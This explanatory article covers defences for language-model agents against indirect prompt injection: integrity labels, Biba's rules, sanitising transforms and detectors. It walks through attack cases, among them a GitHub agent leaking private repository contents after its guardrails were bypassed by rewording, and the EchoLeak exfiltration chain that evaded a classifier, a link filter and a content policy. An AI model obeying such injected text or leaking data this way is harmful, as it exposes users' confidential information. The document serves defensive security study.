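# Sanitising untrusted data and requiring declared transforms before an AI agent's privileged actions

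## Injected instructions, untrusted data and privileged actions

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. When a user gives it a task in ordinary language, the model reads emails, web pages, files or logs to find out what the task needs, and it can then send a message, edit a file, run a command or move money. Strangers wrote much of what it reads, so an attacker can place text in a web page or an email that the model follows as a command. This attack is called *indirect prompt injection*, and the planted text is an *injected instruction*. *Untrusted data* is any content that someone other than the agent's user or operator could have written or influenced, whether or not it contains an attack.

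One defence, adapted from an old practice in computer security, restricts how untrusted data can enter *privileged actions*. These are tool calls with consequences that the attacker could not cause alone, such as a payment, a file write or an outgoing message. Untrusted data may enter such an action only after a named, trusted procedure, called a *transform*, has processed it, and only if the rules for that action accept that transform. A transform can be as simple as checking that a string is a date.

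### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that such agents run. The application sends the model a conversation history and a list of tools with their parameters. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a request to call a tool with arguments the model generates. The request is only text in an agreed format, and the application can execute it or not. In the simplest design, the application always executes the request, appends the result to the history and queries the model again, until the model returns a final answer.

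Each message in the history has a role: *system* for the developer's standing instructions, *user* for the task, *assistant* for the model's own output, and *tool* for results. Before every query, the application joins all the messages and their role markers into a single string, which the model uses to generate its next output. Training can teach a model to give the markers weight, but it cannot make them a barrier like the one an operating system puts between two programs' memory. Security researcher Ariel Fogel likewise said, in a talk reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, that models process one sequence of tokens and that no reliable mechanism enforces a privilege boundary between the system prompt, the user's query and the content an agent retrieves.

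Tool results are supposed to influence what the model does, so telling it to ignore any instructions in them would not solve this. An assistant asked to complete today's tasks in a to-do app has to read the list and act on it. Information and commands arrive through the same channel in the same language. They differ in the authority of whoever wrote them, which the text does not reliably show. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the standard example, in which a user asks for a summary of an inbox, one email contains an order to forward all files to an outside address, and the model processes the request and the order in the same context.

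This attack requires very little access. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the model, the system message and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Their attacker can only tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls. Costa and colleagues add that a model can misread its user and make a harmful call without any attacker involved. Labels on data do not catch that kind of error.

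### A public issue and a private repository

The clearest reported example involves GitHub, which hosts code in public and private repositories. Outsiders can open an "issue" (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and GitHub's Agentic Workflows let a language model respond to such events. Levi's *GitLost*, a July 2026 report from the security company Noma, describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in reply, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi's team opened an issue that looked like a note from a sales executive after a customer meeting, and an automation assigned it. The agent then fetched the README files from a public and a private repository and posted their contents in a comment that anyone could read.

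GitHub had guardrails against this leak, but the team bypassed them by trying different wordings until one led the model to recast its answer instead of refusing. The leak also depended on the organisation's configuration. According to GitHub's documentation, the tools can read the current repository and public ones by default, and access to other private repositories requires additional authentication. Forkast reports that GitHub updated its documentation instead of issuing a security advisory.

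This was a proof of concept by a company that sells protection for agents, not an actual theft. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) had demonstrated a similar attack a year earlier. A user asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in a public repository, and the agent copied private details, including a salary, into a public pull request (a proposed code change). The tools worked as designed. The desktop application asked users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users switch to "always allow" and stop checking.

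Attackers are also trying this outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) reports injection attempts in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. One attempt was inside an HTML comment in an issue. Browsers do not display such comments, so a maintainer could have read the issue carefully without noticing the attempt, but a model reading the raw text would still receive it.

### What an attacker may control in a payment

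A payment example makes the parts of the problem easier to separate. Suppose a firm's assistant reads supplier emails and can call `pay(account, amount, memo)`, where the memo is a short text sent with the transfer. An employee asks the assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice. An attacker who can write or alter an email may gain control of four things.

The account determines who receives the money. An email is a poor source for it, since the firm will usually have the supplier's bank details on file. The amount is harder to protect because it legitimately comes from the invoice, so the firm has to accept some outside influence over it and can only decide how much. The memo is mostly harmless to the payment itself, but other software may read it later, a hazard that escaping and parameterised queries are designed to address. The decision to pay at all is not an argument of the call.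 An attacker who controls only that decision can still make the firm pay a genuine supplier the right sum twice, or before the goods arrive, with every field correct.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes a similar distinction in general terms. An injection succeeds when the model obeys it and, as a result, the agent makes a call outside its plan or a value used by the plan is corrupted. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) examines an added call from the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used test suite for attacks on agents. A bill includes an instruction to also pay the attacker a fixed sum, so the attacker determines both the decision to make that payment and its destination.

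A corrupted value can be much harder to notice than an injected instruction. For example, someone might replace the account number on a real invoice. The employee did ask for the payment, so the assistant sends the money to a thief, as a human clerk might. Software that searches emails for injected instructions would find none, because nothing in the invoice is addressed to the model. The account number therefore needs its own protection, even if the decision to pay is well protected.

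### Sources, sinks and labels

The vocabulary for such protection comes from taint analysis, which *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) traces to compiler security in the 1970s. A *source* is a place where data enters the system, such as the tool that fetches email. A *sink* is a point where data takes effect in a privileged action. It can be a single argument of a tool call, such as the account field of `pay`. An *integrity label*, which the model does not control, records whether untrusted data could have influenced a value. *Taint tracking* carries the untrusted label from a value to everything computed from it. A violation occurs when a value with that label reaches a privileged sink without passing through a sanitiser.

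*Beyond Pattern Matching* offers this for agents as an untested design. Costa and colleagues built a working system, and their definitions are simple enough to apply by hand. In the plainest version there are two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. Combining two values combines their labels with an operation called the join, written ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U.

A value derived from any untrusted input is itself untrusted. A finer version labels each value with the set of people who could have written it, and the join is then the union of the sets. For example, a sentence drawn from a colleague's note and a supplier's email has the label {colleague, supplier}. The application keeps labels in a metadata field beside the data, so adding text to an email saying it is from the finance director doesn't change the email's label.

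In an ordinary program, the tracker can follow a value from one variable to the next. A language model allows nothing so precise, because nobody can say in general which words of the input shaped which words of the output. Costa and colleagues therefore take the cautious course and give each output the join of the labels of everything in the model's context. Their policy for consequential actions, applied to the payment, requires

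label(decision) ⊔ label(account) ⊔ label(amount) ⊔ label(memo) = T.

The history starts with the employee's request, which has label T. The assistant then fetches the supplier's email, which has label U, so the history's label becomes T ⊔ U = U. The model next outputs a call to `pay`. Because this output comes from that history, the decision to call `pay` and all three arguments get label U. The condition fails, and the application refuses the call. It refuses even if the employee typed the account number into the original request, because the model copied the number from a context that also contained the email.

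Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how labels would stop a GitHub attack of this type. The public issue is labelled "untrusted" and the content of the private repository "private", and a policy bars an agent from posting to a public channel when its context carries both labels. Unlike GitHub's guardrails, this policy works regardless of how the issue is worded.

### Biba's rule and its cost

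The principle underneath is older than language models by decades. Ken Biba set it out in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for a US Air Force project to build a secure shared computer. Each active process *s* and each store of data *o* has an integrity level *i*, where higher means more trustworthy. In the compact notation of Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, the strict policy has two parts:

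- *s* may read *o* only if *i(s)* ≤ *i(o)*;
- *s* may write to *o* only if *i(o)* ≤ *i(s)*.

The ban on writing upward stops low-integrity processes from writing directly to high-integrity objects. The ban on reading downward blocks the indirect route, in which a high-integrity process reads low-integrity data and passes it on. Biba proved that the two bans together are sufficient. If a process *s* reads *o₁* and writes to *o₂*, their integrity levels satisfy *i(o₂)* ≤ *i(s)* ≤ *i(o₁)*. Repeating this step shows that, along a chain of any length, the last object's integrity is no higher than the first's. Under the strict policy, nothing a stranger wrote can reach the payment system, however many intermediaries there are.

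The assistant also cannot do its work, because its power to pay gives it a high level and it may not read supplier emails, which have a low one. The 1977 report acknowledges this drawback, "making many objects inaccessible", and GitHub's own product now shows how it affects agents. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* ranks content from "merged" through "approved", "unapproved" and "none" down to "blocked", according to its author and whether a maintainer has endorsed it (deliberately raised its trust label). According to GitHub's documentation, a gateway removes anything below a set minimum before the model sees it. For public repositories the minimum is "approved", which admits owners, members and collaborators, so an issue opened by a stranger would never reach the model. But in GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance, the operator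 lowers the minimum to "unapproved" so that the agent can see issues from outside contributors. Outsiders file many of the reports such an agent is there to handle, so admitting those reports removes the protection where it is most needed.

Biba also described a milder rule, the low-water mark, which lets a process read anything but lowers its integrity level to match any lower-integrity data it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this rule to agents by barring the model from authorising high-integrity actions once it has read untrusted data. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* describes a mechanism with much the same effect, a "fence" that revokes every tool an injection might call, at or before the first untrusted read of a session. The payment assistant could now open the invoice, but it could not then pay it. In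 1977, MITRE found the rule's behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a process can disable itself by reading the wrong data and can recover only by starting again.

The loss extends to ordinary requests. Costa and colleagues consider an agent asked to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to a named person on Slack. The user's request alone determines which tools to call and who the recipient is. A simple agent nevertheless breaks the rule that each call must come from trusted inputs, because the emails are already in its context when it composes the second call. Their remedy starts by labelling the parts of a call separately. For a message, the decision to send and the recipient must be trusted, while the body may depend on untrusted content. Applied to `pay`, this would allow untrusted content in the memo but require the account to be trusted. It does not settle how to treat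 the amount, which has to come from the supplier's invoice but which the firm cannot simply accept as it stands.

That figure from the email has to be validated before the agent uses it in a payment. Biba's third policy, the ring policy, lets a process read data at any level, provided that it validates what it has read. In a language-model agent, however, the attacker is trying to steer the process that reads the data, so that process's own validation offers little protection once the attack has succeeded. A transform outside the model's control therefore has to do the validation. A separate piece of code, the gate, then checks before each privileged action that the required transform has been applied.

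Other defences include detectors, which estimate whether a text contains an attack, whereas a required transform applies to all untrusted data. Training makes a model less likely to obey an injected instruction, and the transform is meant for cases where the model still obeys. Another approach is to remove tools or follow Meta's "Rule of Two", which, according to Infosecurity Magazine, allows an unsupervised agent at most two of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. These restrictions improve safety by giving up the task, while a transform is meant to let the agent both read the supplier's email and make payments.

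## Sanitising data for a program with a fixed grammar

The memo in the payment example does little harm to the payment itself, but the firm's accounting software may later put it in a database query, a web page or a file name. Databases, browsers and file systems each have a fixed grammar, rules that determine which parts of a string count as commands, names or values. An attacker who writes the memo wants part of it to count as a command. A *sanitising transform* removes, escapes, checks or re-encodes parts of untrusted data so that a particular receiver can handle it safely. Because the receiver's grammar is fixed, a programmer can work out in advance which characters could turn data into a command, and can sometimes prove that the transform neutralises all of them. A language model has no escape syntax, so no comparable proof exists for text that a model will read.

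### Kinds of transform

*Escaping* rewrites characters with a special role so that the receiving program treats them as ordinary text. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, a single quote marks the start and end of a text value, and two single quotes together inside a value stand for one. An escaping function therefore changes the supplier name O'Brien Ltd to O''Brien Ltd, and the database recovers the original name when it reads the query.

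*Validation* accepts or rejects a value without changing it. This works well for values with a narrow legitimate form, such as an amount made up of digits and a decimal point. It works badly for names, because a rule that forbids single quotes would stop some attacks but also reject a supplier called O'Brien.

*Canonicalisation* converts different spellings of the same thing to one standard spelling. File paths need it because two different paths can lead to the same file if one contains steps up to a parent folder or passes through a symbolic link (a file system entry that points to another location). Canonicalisation gives no protection alone, but later comparisons are unreliable without it.

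*Allowlist filtering* lets through only items on a permitted list, such as three currency codes or a set of web domains. Unlike a list of forbidden items, it rejects anything the programmer did not foresee. The filter has to check the same value that the receiver will act on, and several of the failures below come from filters that did not.

A programmer can also leave the value unchanged and pass it separately from the code. In a parameterised query, the query text contains a placeholder, and the program sends the value to the database in another part of the message. An argument array gives a program its arguments as a list, so no command shell (the program that interprets typed command lines) has to split a line of text into pieces.

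### The parse-tree condition

Suppose the assistant looks up a supplier's bank details, and the accounting software builds the query from a template:

`SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = '□'`

The supplier's name, taken from the email, replaces the box. The database's parser then turns the finished string into a *parse tree*, which shows how the query's smallest pieces, its leaves, combine into larger grammatical units. This tree contains the column to return, the table to search and a condition. The condition consists of the column `name`, an equals sign and a text value. The programmer intends the email to fill in that text value and change nothing else.

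Write *C*[*s*] for the template with the string *s* in its gap, *T* for the transform, parse_R for the receiver's parser, and *t*[*v*] for the intended tree with the value *v* in its leaf. The transform is correct for this template and this receiver if, for every input *x* that *T* accepts,

parse_R(*C*[*T*(*x*)]) = *t*[*x*].

The equation requires the tree to keep its shape and the leaf to hold the value the sender wrote. If *T* rejects *x*, the software does not build a query.

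Without any transform, the name Miller Ltd gives the intended tree, but O'Brien Ltd causes a database error. Its quote ends the text value after the letter O, and the remaining text is not valid SQL. An honest supplier can break the query this way by accident, and an attacker would choose the remaining text to be valid SQL.

Doubling the quotes fixes this for every name. After the template's opening quote, a standard SQL parser ends the text value only at a quote that is not immediately followed by another. Because *T* doubles each quote in *x*, the parser reads the quotes in *T*(*x*) from left to right in pairs, treating each pair as one quote character. The first unpaired quote is the template's closing quote, so the text value is exactly *x*.

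The condition is a strict version of one in Su and Wassermann's *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006). The paper models a web application as a function that joins fixed strings to filtered inputs. It defines a query as an attack if the query parses but at least one input is not the complete text under a single parse-tree node of a permitted type. The programmer decides which types to permit, for instance only numbers and text, or also column names or whole conditions. Su and Wassermann's tool, SQLCHECK, puts markers around each input and parses the finished query with a grammar that accepts marked text only in permitted places. They proved that this procedure passes a query exactly when it is grammatical and not an attack under the definition.

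Su and Wassermann also tested SQLCHECK on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. For each language, it blocked all 18,424 attempted attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, adding about three milliseconds per query. An independent group had compiled the inputs from published exploits, but none were designed to defeat SQLCHECK.

Ray and Ligatti, in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), showed that the definition permits some inputs that are code and rejects some that are not. A function call can match a single node and still be code. So can a column's name, if the application inserts it without quotes into a password test, because the test then compares the column with itself and always succeeds. SQLCHECK's test configuration permitted names. An application that joins a file name and an extension into one text value violates the definition, although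 neither input is code.

Their alternative allows untrusted characters only inside *closed values*, such as a number or a piece of text, which contain no variables and leave the receiver nothing to evaluate. Even a number can be code under this rule, as when it sets the width of a column in a command that creates a table. The "intended leaf" in the equation above must therefore be a place for a value. The file-name case then causes no trouble if the software joins the two pieces first and transforms the result as a single *x*.

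Ray and Ligatti also proved, for a simplified form of SQL, that any application that always copies some untrusted input unchanged into its query is open to code injection. The proof constructs an input that injects code for each kind of value the original input could have been part of. So if the input isn't transformed, no wording of the query template can prevent injection.

### Why a separate parameter meets the condition

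The parameterised form of the supplier query is

`SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

The database parses this text before it has the supplier's name, producing a tree that is complete except for one empty value leaf. It then puts *x* into that leaf without ever parsing it as SQL, so no *x* can change the tree. The equation therefore holds for every input without a transform or a list of dangerous characters. Stephen Chong of Harvard lists such prepared statements as a case of "no executable data" in lecture slides on language-based security.

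This argument holds only if the database receives the value separately from the query text. Some client libraries imitate parameters by escaping the value and pasting it into the query text before sending it. The programmer's code looks the same, but the guarantee then depends on the library's escaping function being correct.

Parameters also work only where the grammar expects a value, so a programmer cannot use one for a table name or sort direction. The usual solution is an allowlist, in which the outside input selects one of several strings that the programmer wrote. Some applications need more freedom. Su and Wassermann mention Bugzilla, a bug tracker that stores whole search conditions for later use. Treating every input as a literal would break this feature.

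Stored text can also lead to a *second-order attack*, in which harmful text sits in a database until another part of the application builds a query from it. For example, a parameterised query can store the memo safely in the payments table, but if a monthly report later pastes the stored memos into a new query, the original parameters don't protect that query, so the report needs its own.

### Mismatches of context, parser and order

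Both *T* and parse_R appear in the equation, so a transform is correct only for a given receiver and a given place in its input. Su and Wassermann give an example in which only the place changes. An online shop looks up stored card numbers by customer name and card type, and the code doubles the quotes in both inputs. The template puts the name between quotes, so the escape is correct there. The card type is a number, and SQL numbers have no quotes around them. An attacker can send a number followed by a condition that is always true. This input contains no quotes to double, so the escape doesn't change it, and the database returns every card number on file. Validation would have stopped this attack, since a rule that accepts only digits would reject the added condition.

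Changing the database can also break the proof. The proof for doubled quotes relied on a parser that doesn't treat backslashes as escape characters. By default, MySQL does treat a backslash inside a text value that way, so a value ending in a backslash can cancel the template's closing quote.

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, call an exploit that uses such a disagreement a *parse tree differential attack*. HTML is especially prone to these attacks because browsers accept malformed pages and repair them by long, intricate rules. A typical HTML sanitiser parses a fragment into a tree, deletes scripts and other active elements, and writes out what remains as text. The browser then parses that text again. If it builds a different tree, something the sanitiser classed as harmless text can become an active element. For example, a parser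 treats the contents of a `noscript` element as markup if scripting is off and as plain text if scripting is on. A sanitiser can avoid the problem by inserting its cleaned tree directly into the page, so that there is no second parse.

File path checks often fail because the steps are in the wrong order. Suppose a tool may write only inside the folder `/work`, and it checks that the requested path begins with `/work/`. The operating system then follows the path, including any `..` steps and symbolic links, and may reach a file outside the folder. The tool has to resolve the path first, check the resolved location and then open that same location. This still fails if an attacker can replace a folder with a symbolic link between the check and the write, in which case the tool has to check the file that the system has actually opened.

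Passing arguments as an array bypasses the shell's parser, but the program that receives them still parses them itself. Most command-line programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, so an attacker who supplies such an argument as a file name can turn on one of the program's features. Quoting the name correctly in a shell command does not prevent this, because the shell removes the quotes before the program starts. A tool can instead put a double hyphen before the name, which many programs accept as the end of the options, or convert the name to a full path, which never begins with a hyphen.

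### Model output as the carrier

In an agent, the model often writes the string that reaches the database or the shell. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe the usual route in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*: untrusted content enters a prompt and gives the attacker some influence over the model's output, which a program then uses as SQL, a file path or a shell command. The model may have translated, shortened or rewritten the content on the way, so a tracker that follows only copied characters would lose track of it. Ray and Ligatti's main definition has this limitation, because it counts only copied characters as injected. Agents need the broader variant that Ray and Ligatti also define, in which anything computed from untrusted input stays untrusted.

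Xu and colleagues found one pattern in existing code that is harder to fit to the parse-tree condition. A user asks a question in ordinary language, the model writes a complete SQL query, and the program runs it. Without a template there is no intended leaf, so the equation has nothing to compare the tree with. A developer can restore the condition by letting the model choose among fixed queries and supply only their parameters. The application can then no longer answer questions that nobody anticipated, and answering those was probably the reason for using a model.

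The largest body of evidence on such failures comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that connects a language model to a command shell, files, a browser and messaging services. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 by mid-May. Most of OpenClaw's weaknesses are unrelated to sanitising. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), which analysed user reports and GitHub issues, attributes 16.7% of the classified weaknesses to injection and 35.3% to access-control failures.

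OpenClaw's command filter is the clearest case of a parser mismatch. Before running a command, the software compared it with an allowlist, and it identified the command by analysing its text. Between 22 and 24 February the developers patched three ways around this filter:

- The shell deletes a backslash followed by a line break and joins the text on either side. The filter treated the pair as an escaped character, so it could miss a command nested inside a quoted string.
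- BusyBox is a single program that contains many tools, including a shell, and selects one by its first argument. The filter recorded the approval under BusyBox itself, so approving one shell command that ran through it approved all the others.
- The filter blocked dangerous options of otherwise safe programs by comparing exact names, while the programs also accepted unambiguous abbreviations of those names.

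Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that the text of a command is enough to identify what will run. The patched filter refuses continued lines, looks inside BusyBox calls, expands abbreviated options before comparing them, and rejects any option it cannot identify. They recommend going further, to a filter that interprets a command as the shell will. This would catch more, but somebody would have to keep the filter's parser in agreement with the shell's as shells and tools change. Starting a fixed set of programs with argument arrays avoids the shell altogether, but many people install OpenClaw to run whatever command a task calls for, which a fixed set would not allow.

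Many of the other failures come from applying a check at the wrong point or missing another way of writing the same value. Among 30 advisories on files and processes, Suwansathit and colleagues found eight in which the software checked a path before resolving symbolic links. In another seven, a guard against requests to internal network addresses missed alternative ways of writing the same address. In seven more, the software applied size limits only after reserving the memory. In the remaining eight, untrusted content went into the files that configure system services and scheduled tasks without any transform.

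Xu and colleagues single out two vulnerabilities from CVE, the public vulnerability catalogue. In CVE-2026-32060, a file path that the model generated led out of the sandbox (the restricted area in which the agent is supposed to work). In CVE-2026-22171, unsanitised media keys let an attacker write files anywhere on the machine. In both cases, the software used a string as a location without checking where it led.

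Similar flaws occur in servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers and classed 81% of them as taint-style, meaning that untrusted input reached a sensitive operation. They examined CVE-2025-5276 in Markdownify, a server that fetches web pages and converts them to simple formatted text. Its tool checked only that the caller had supplied an address, so an attacker who influenced the model could make the server request pages from its own internal network and return them.

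A contributor then added a filter that accepted only web addresses and refused private network addresses. A user soon pointed out that the filter had the same weaknesses as the project it was based on. The patched code checks the host name in the address, but the request goes to whatever machine that name resolves to, and a redirect may then send it to another. A reliable check has to apply to the destination of each connection the server opens.

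Shi and colleagues instead regard patches of this kind as piecemeal and costly. They propose adding security warnings to the tool descriptions that the model reads, and having the model review its own call. With these changes, attacks succeeded with 0.13% of 792 malicious prompts. This could help users of a server that nobody maintains. But it leaves the decision to the model, which the attacker is trying to influence, and a low rate on a fixed set of prompts is much weaker than a guarantee for every *x*. A check on the destination would give that guarantee for this flaw, whatever the model had read.

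### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, combined several of these mismatches. Ravia (2025) disclosed it for the security group Aim Labs in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Copilot is a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and documents. An outsider only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential files and leak the files' contents through its answer.

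Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before public disclosure in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the researchers got past three safeguards in Copilot. The first was a classifier that checked incoming text for injected instructions, but it relied on them being recognisable as orders to an AI. The researchers worded their email as a request to its human reader, and the classifier let it through.

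The email led Copilot to include in its answer a link whose address contained the confidential data. An output filter was supposed to remove external links. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text that allows two forms of link. In an inline link, the address directly follows the link text, and in a reference link, it is on a separate line. The filter removed only inline links, but the program that displayed the answer also accepted reference links, so the filter covered only part of that program's grammar.

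At this stage the employee would still have had to click. The researchers removed that step by having Copilot write an image in the reference form. The chat window fetches images as soon as it displays an answer, so displaying the answer was enough to send a request with the data in it.

The browser still blocked that request because the attacker's server was not on the chat page's content security policy, an allowlist of domains from which a page may load material. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers searched the permitted domains for a way around this, concentrating on SharePoint and Teams. They found a Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it as a parameter. The policy allowed the browser to contact this service because it was on a permitted Microsoft domain, but could not stop the service from forwarding the data to the attacker.

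The parse-tree condition applies to the chat window as well as to a database. The page is the template, and Copilot's answer fills the gap. If the answer may occupy only a text leaf, any link or image in it breaks the condition, whichever notation the model used. Displaying answers as plain text would have closed this channel without a list of Markdown forms to maintain, but users would have lost clickable references. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon accepted this loss and stopped displaying links in Amazon Q for Business after a similar finding. It also describes an earlier Copilot attack that hid inbox data in a clickable link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, so it already knew about leaks through links when Aim Labs reported EchoLeak.

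According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's later changes include stripping reference links and embedded images from incoming external content. This removes ready-made links that the model could copy from an attacker's text, but it does not limit which links the model can write. The application could instead create the links itself from the list of documents its search returned, and let the model choose only which to show.

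### Well-formed and still wrong

The query `DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?` meets the condition for every value of the parameter. If an email leads the assistant to supply 4172 instead of 4127, the database receives the tree the programmer intended but deletes the wrong invoice. A thief's bank account number also passes any test of form, because it is a genuine account number.

OpenClaw also had flaws of this type. It runs some of the agent's tools in a container, an isolated environment managed by software called Docker, and its settings list the folders that the container can access. OpenClaw passed each entry to Docker as a separate item in an argument array, so an entry could not add other arguments to the command, but it did not check which folders the entries named. Anyone who could influence the settings could add Docker's control channel to the list, and a program inside the container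 could then use that channel to take over the host machine. The fix added 691 lines of code, including a list of forbidden locations.

Its messaging adapters had a comparable flaw in how they identified senders. Suwansathit and colleagues count thirteen advisories in which a sender allowlist also accepted display names or user names, which their owners can change. A stranger could therefore get past the allowlist by adopting a permitted name. For Telegram, the developers had written a test to confirm that matching by user name worked, and the patch kept the test but reversed the expected result.

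Stolen data can also leave in a well-formed value. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent look up sensitive data in a Gmail inbox and visit a valid web address that contained the data. The paper reports that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. To stop it, the agent's software would have needed a rule about which addresses the agent may visit once it has read private mail. The invoice query needs a similar rule, for example that the supplier who sent the email must also have issued the invoice. These rules authorise an action's effect, and the policy for the action has to supply them.

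## Filtering text that a language model will read

The proofs for SQL depend on places in the grammar where text can only be a value, and a language model's context has no such places. Any passage the model can interpret may change its output, even if the developer puts it in quotation marks.

Write P(*a* | *C*[*T*(*x*)]) for the probability that the model chooses action *a* when the transformed text *T*(*x*) fills the gap in prompt *C*. A guarantee comparable to the parse-tree condition would say that the sender's words cannot affect this choice. For all texts *x* and *x′* and every action *a*,

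P(*a* | *C*[*T*(*x*)]) = P(*a* | *C*[*T*(*x′*)]).

The only transform that satisfies the equation for every possible model returns the same string for every email. A transform that keeps some of the email's content might be enough for a particular model, but developers have no practical way to prove it. Users often don't want the equation to hold anyway, because an assistant that handles complaints and invoices differently has to choose its action based on what it reads.

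Filters for model input therefore have a more limited purpose. Some completely remove a particular feature of the text, which ordinary code can verify. The rest reduce the chance that the model will obey an injected instruction, by an amount that only experiments can measure.

### Stripping characters, markup and fake delimiters

Zscaler's *Output Sanitization* documents an exact filter in unusual detail. Zscaler is a security company whose MCP server lets agents manage its products. Administrators can type free text into fields such as rule descriptions, and Zscaler's systems return that text verbatim. The server passes every string value in every tool result through three stages before the agent receives it:

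1. The first stage deletes invisible and control characters, including zero-width characters, soft hyphens and the codes that reverse the direction of displayed text. Tabs and line breaks stay.
2. The second deletes every HTML tag and comment but keeps the printable text. It reduces a Markdown image to its caption, so that the image's address never reaches the agent, and turns a link into plain text followed by the visible address.
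3. The third examines the label on each fenced code block, which normally names a programming language. If the label contains one of eleven words, such as "system", "developer" or "override", the server changes it to "text". The contents of the block stay.

The first stage offers the same kind of guarantee as SQL escaping, because no character on the list remains in the output, whatever the input. Anyone who reviews the field afterwards also sees nearly everything the model will receive. The second stage would remove the injection attempt that Microsoft found in an HTML comment, but white text on a white background would survive because that stage deletes the styling and keeps the words.

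The order of the stages matters here too, because an invisible character in the middle of the word "system" would hide the word from the third stage if the first stage had not deleted the character. Deleting these characters can damage text in some languages, though. Persian spelling uses one of the zero-width characters, and text that mixes Hebrew or Arabic with Latin letters sometimes needs the direction codes.

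The third stage is weaker because it relies on a list of eleven forbidden words. Any other word passes, and an attacker can imitate a system message without using a code block. An application can do somewhat better with its own prompt format by deleting from any untrusted text the reserved markers that open a message. An email then cannot contain a genuine marker, but it can still contain a sentence that claims to come from the developer.

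Zscaler acknowledges this limit. A rule description that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions passes through all three stages unchanged, and the company leaves it to the model to handle. More stages of the same sort would not help, because the instruction contains only letters, spaces and punctuation, which legitimate descriptions also need.

### Marking the untrusted passage

*Spotlighting* keeps the text but marks where it came from. In the simplest version, the application puts delimiters around each tool result and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Other versions insert a marker between the words or encode the whole passage, for example in Base64, so that it looks nothing like the developer's instructions. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) cites the original finding that spotlighting cut attack success from over 50% to under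 2%.

The application knows which text came from a tool, so it can mark that text accurately. If it picks new delimiters for every request, a sender cannot guess them and fake the end of the passage. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes one scheme that varies its prompts for this reason. But the marks have an effect only if the model takes them into account. Encoding the passage doesn't remove this dependence, because the model has to decode the passage to use it, and by then it has read the injected instruction.

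Later tests of plain delimiters found much less protection. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, ran four fixed attacks from AgentDojo against an agent based on GPT-4.1. At least one of the four worked in 54.5% of cases without delimiters and 51.5% with them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, measured a larger drop on GPT-4o, where delimiters reduced the success rate of one of AgentDojo's strongest fixed attacks from 42.2% to 32.1%. The models and tasks differ from those in the original study, so its 2% may not hold for a new system.

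### Classifiers that block

A classifier reads a tool result before the agent does and estimates how likely the text is to contain an injection. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software withholds the text or stops the agent. Meta's PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard are small language models trained on examples of attacks and harmless text.

DataSentinel detects instructions in text using a model trained to be easily distracted by them. It prompts the model to repeat a secret code and ignore the text being checked. If the code is missing from the answer, DataSentinel treats the text as containing an instruction.

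Text that the classifier rejects never reaches the agent, but text it accepts may still contain an attack. In tests by Shi, Zhu and colleagues, Protect AI's detector missed 22% of the contaminated tool results and DataSentinel missed 49%, although the attacks were fixed and well known. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a single developer's evaluation of his own tool, hand-written patterns caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler attacks without obvious keywords.

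False alarms matter because nearly all the text an agent reads is harmless. Protect AI's detector flagged 28% of clean tool results in the same tests. If that rate held for the firm's inbox, the assistant would lose 280 of every 1,000 honest supplier emails. Das and colleagues tested a blocking detector that stopped every attack on a GPT-4o agent, but it also cut the share of user tasks the agent completed with no attack present from 69% to 7%.

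### Models that delete the instructions

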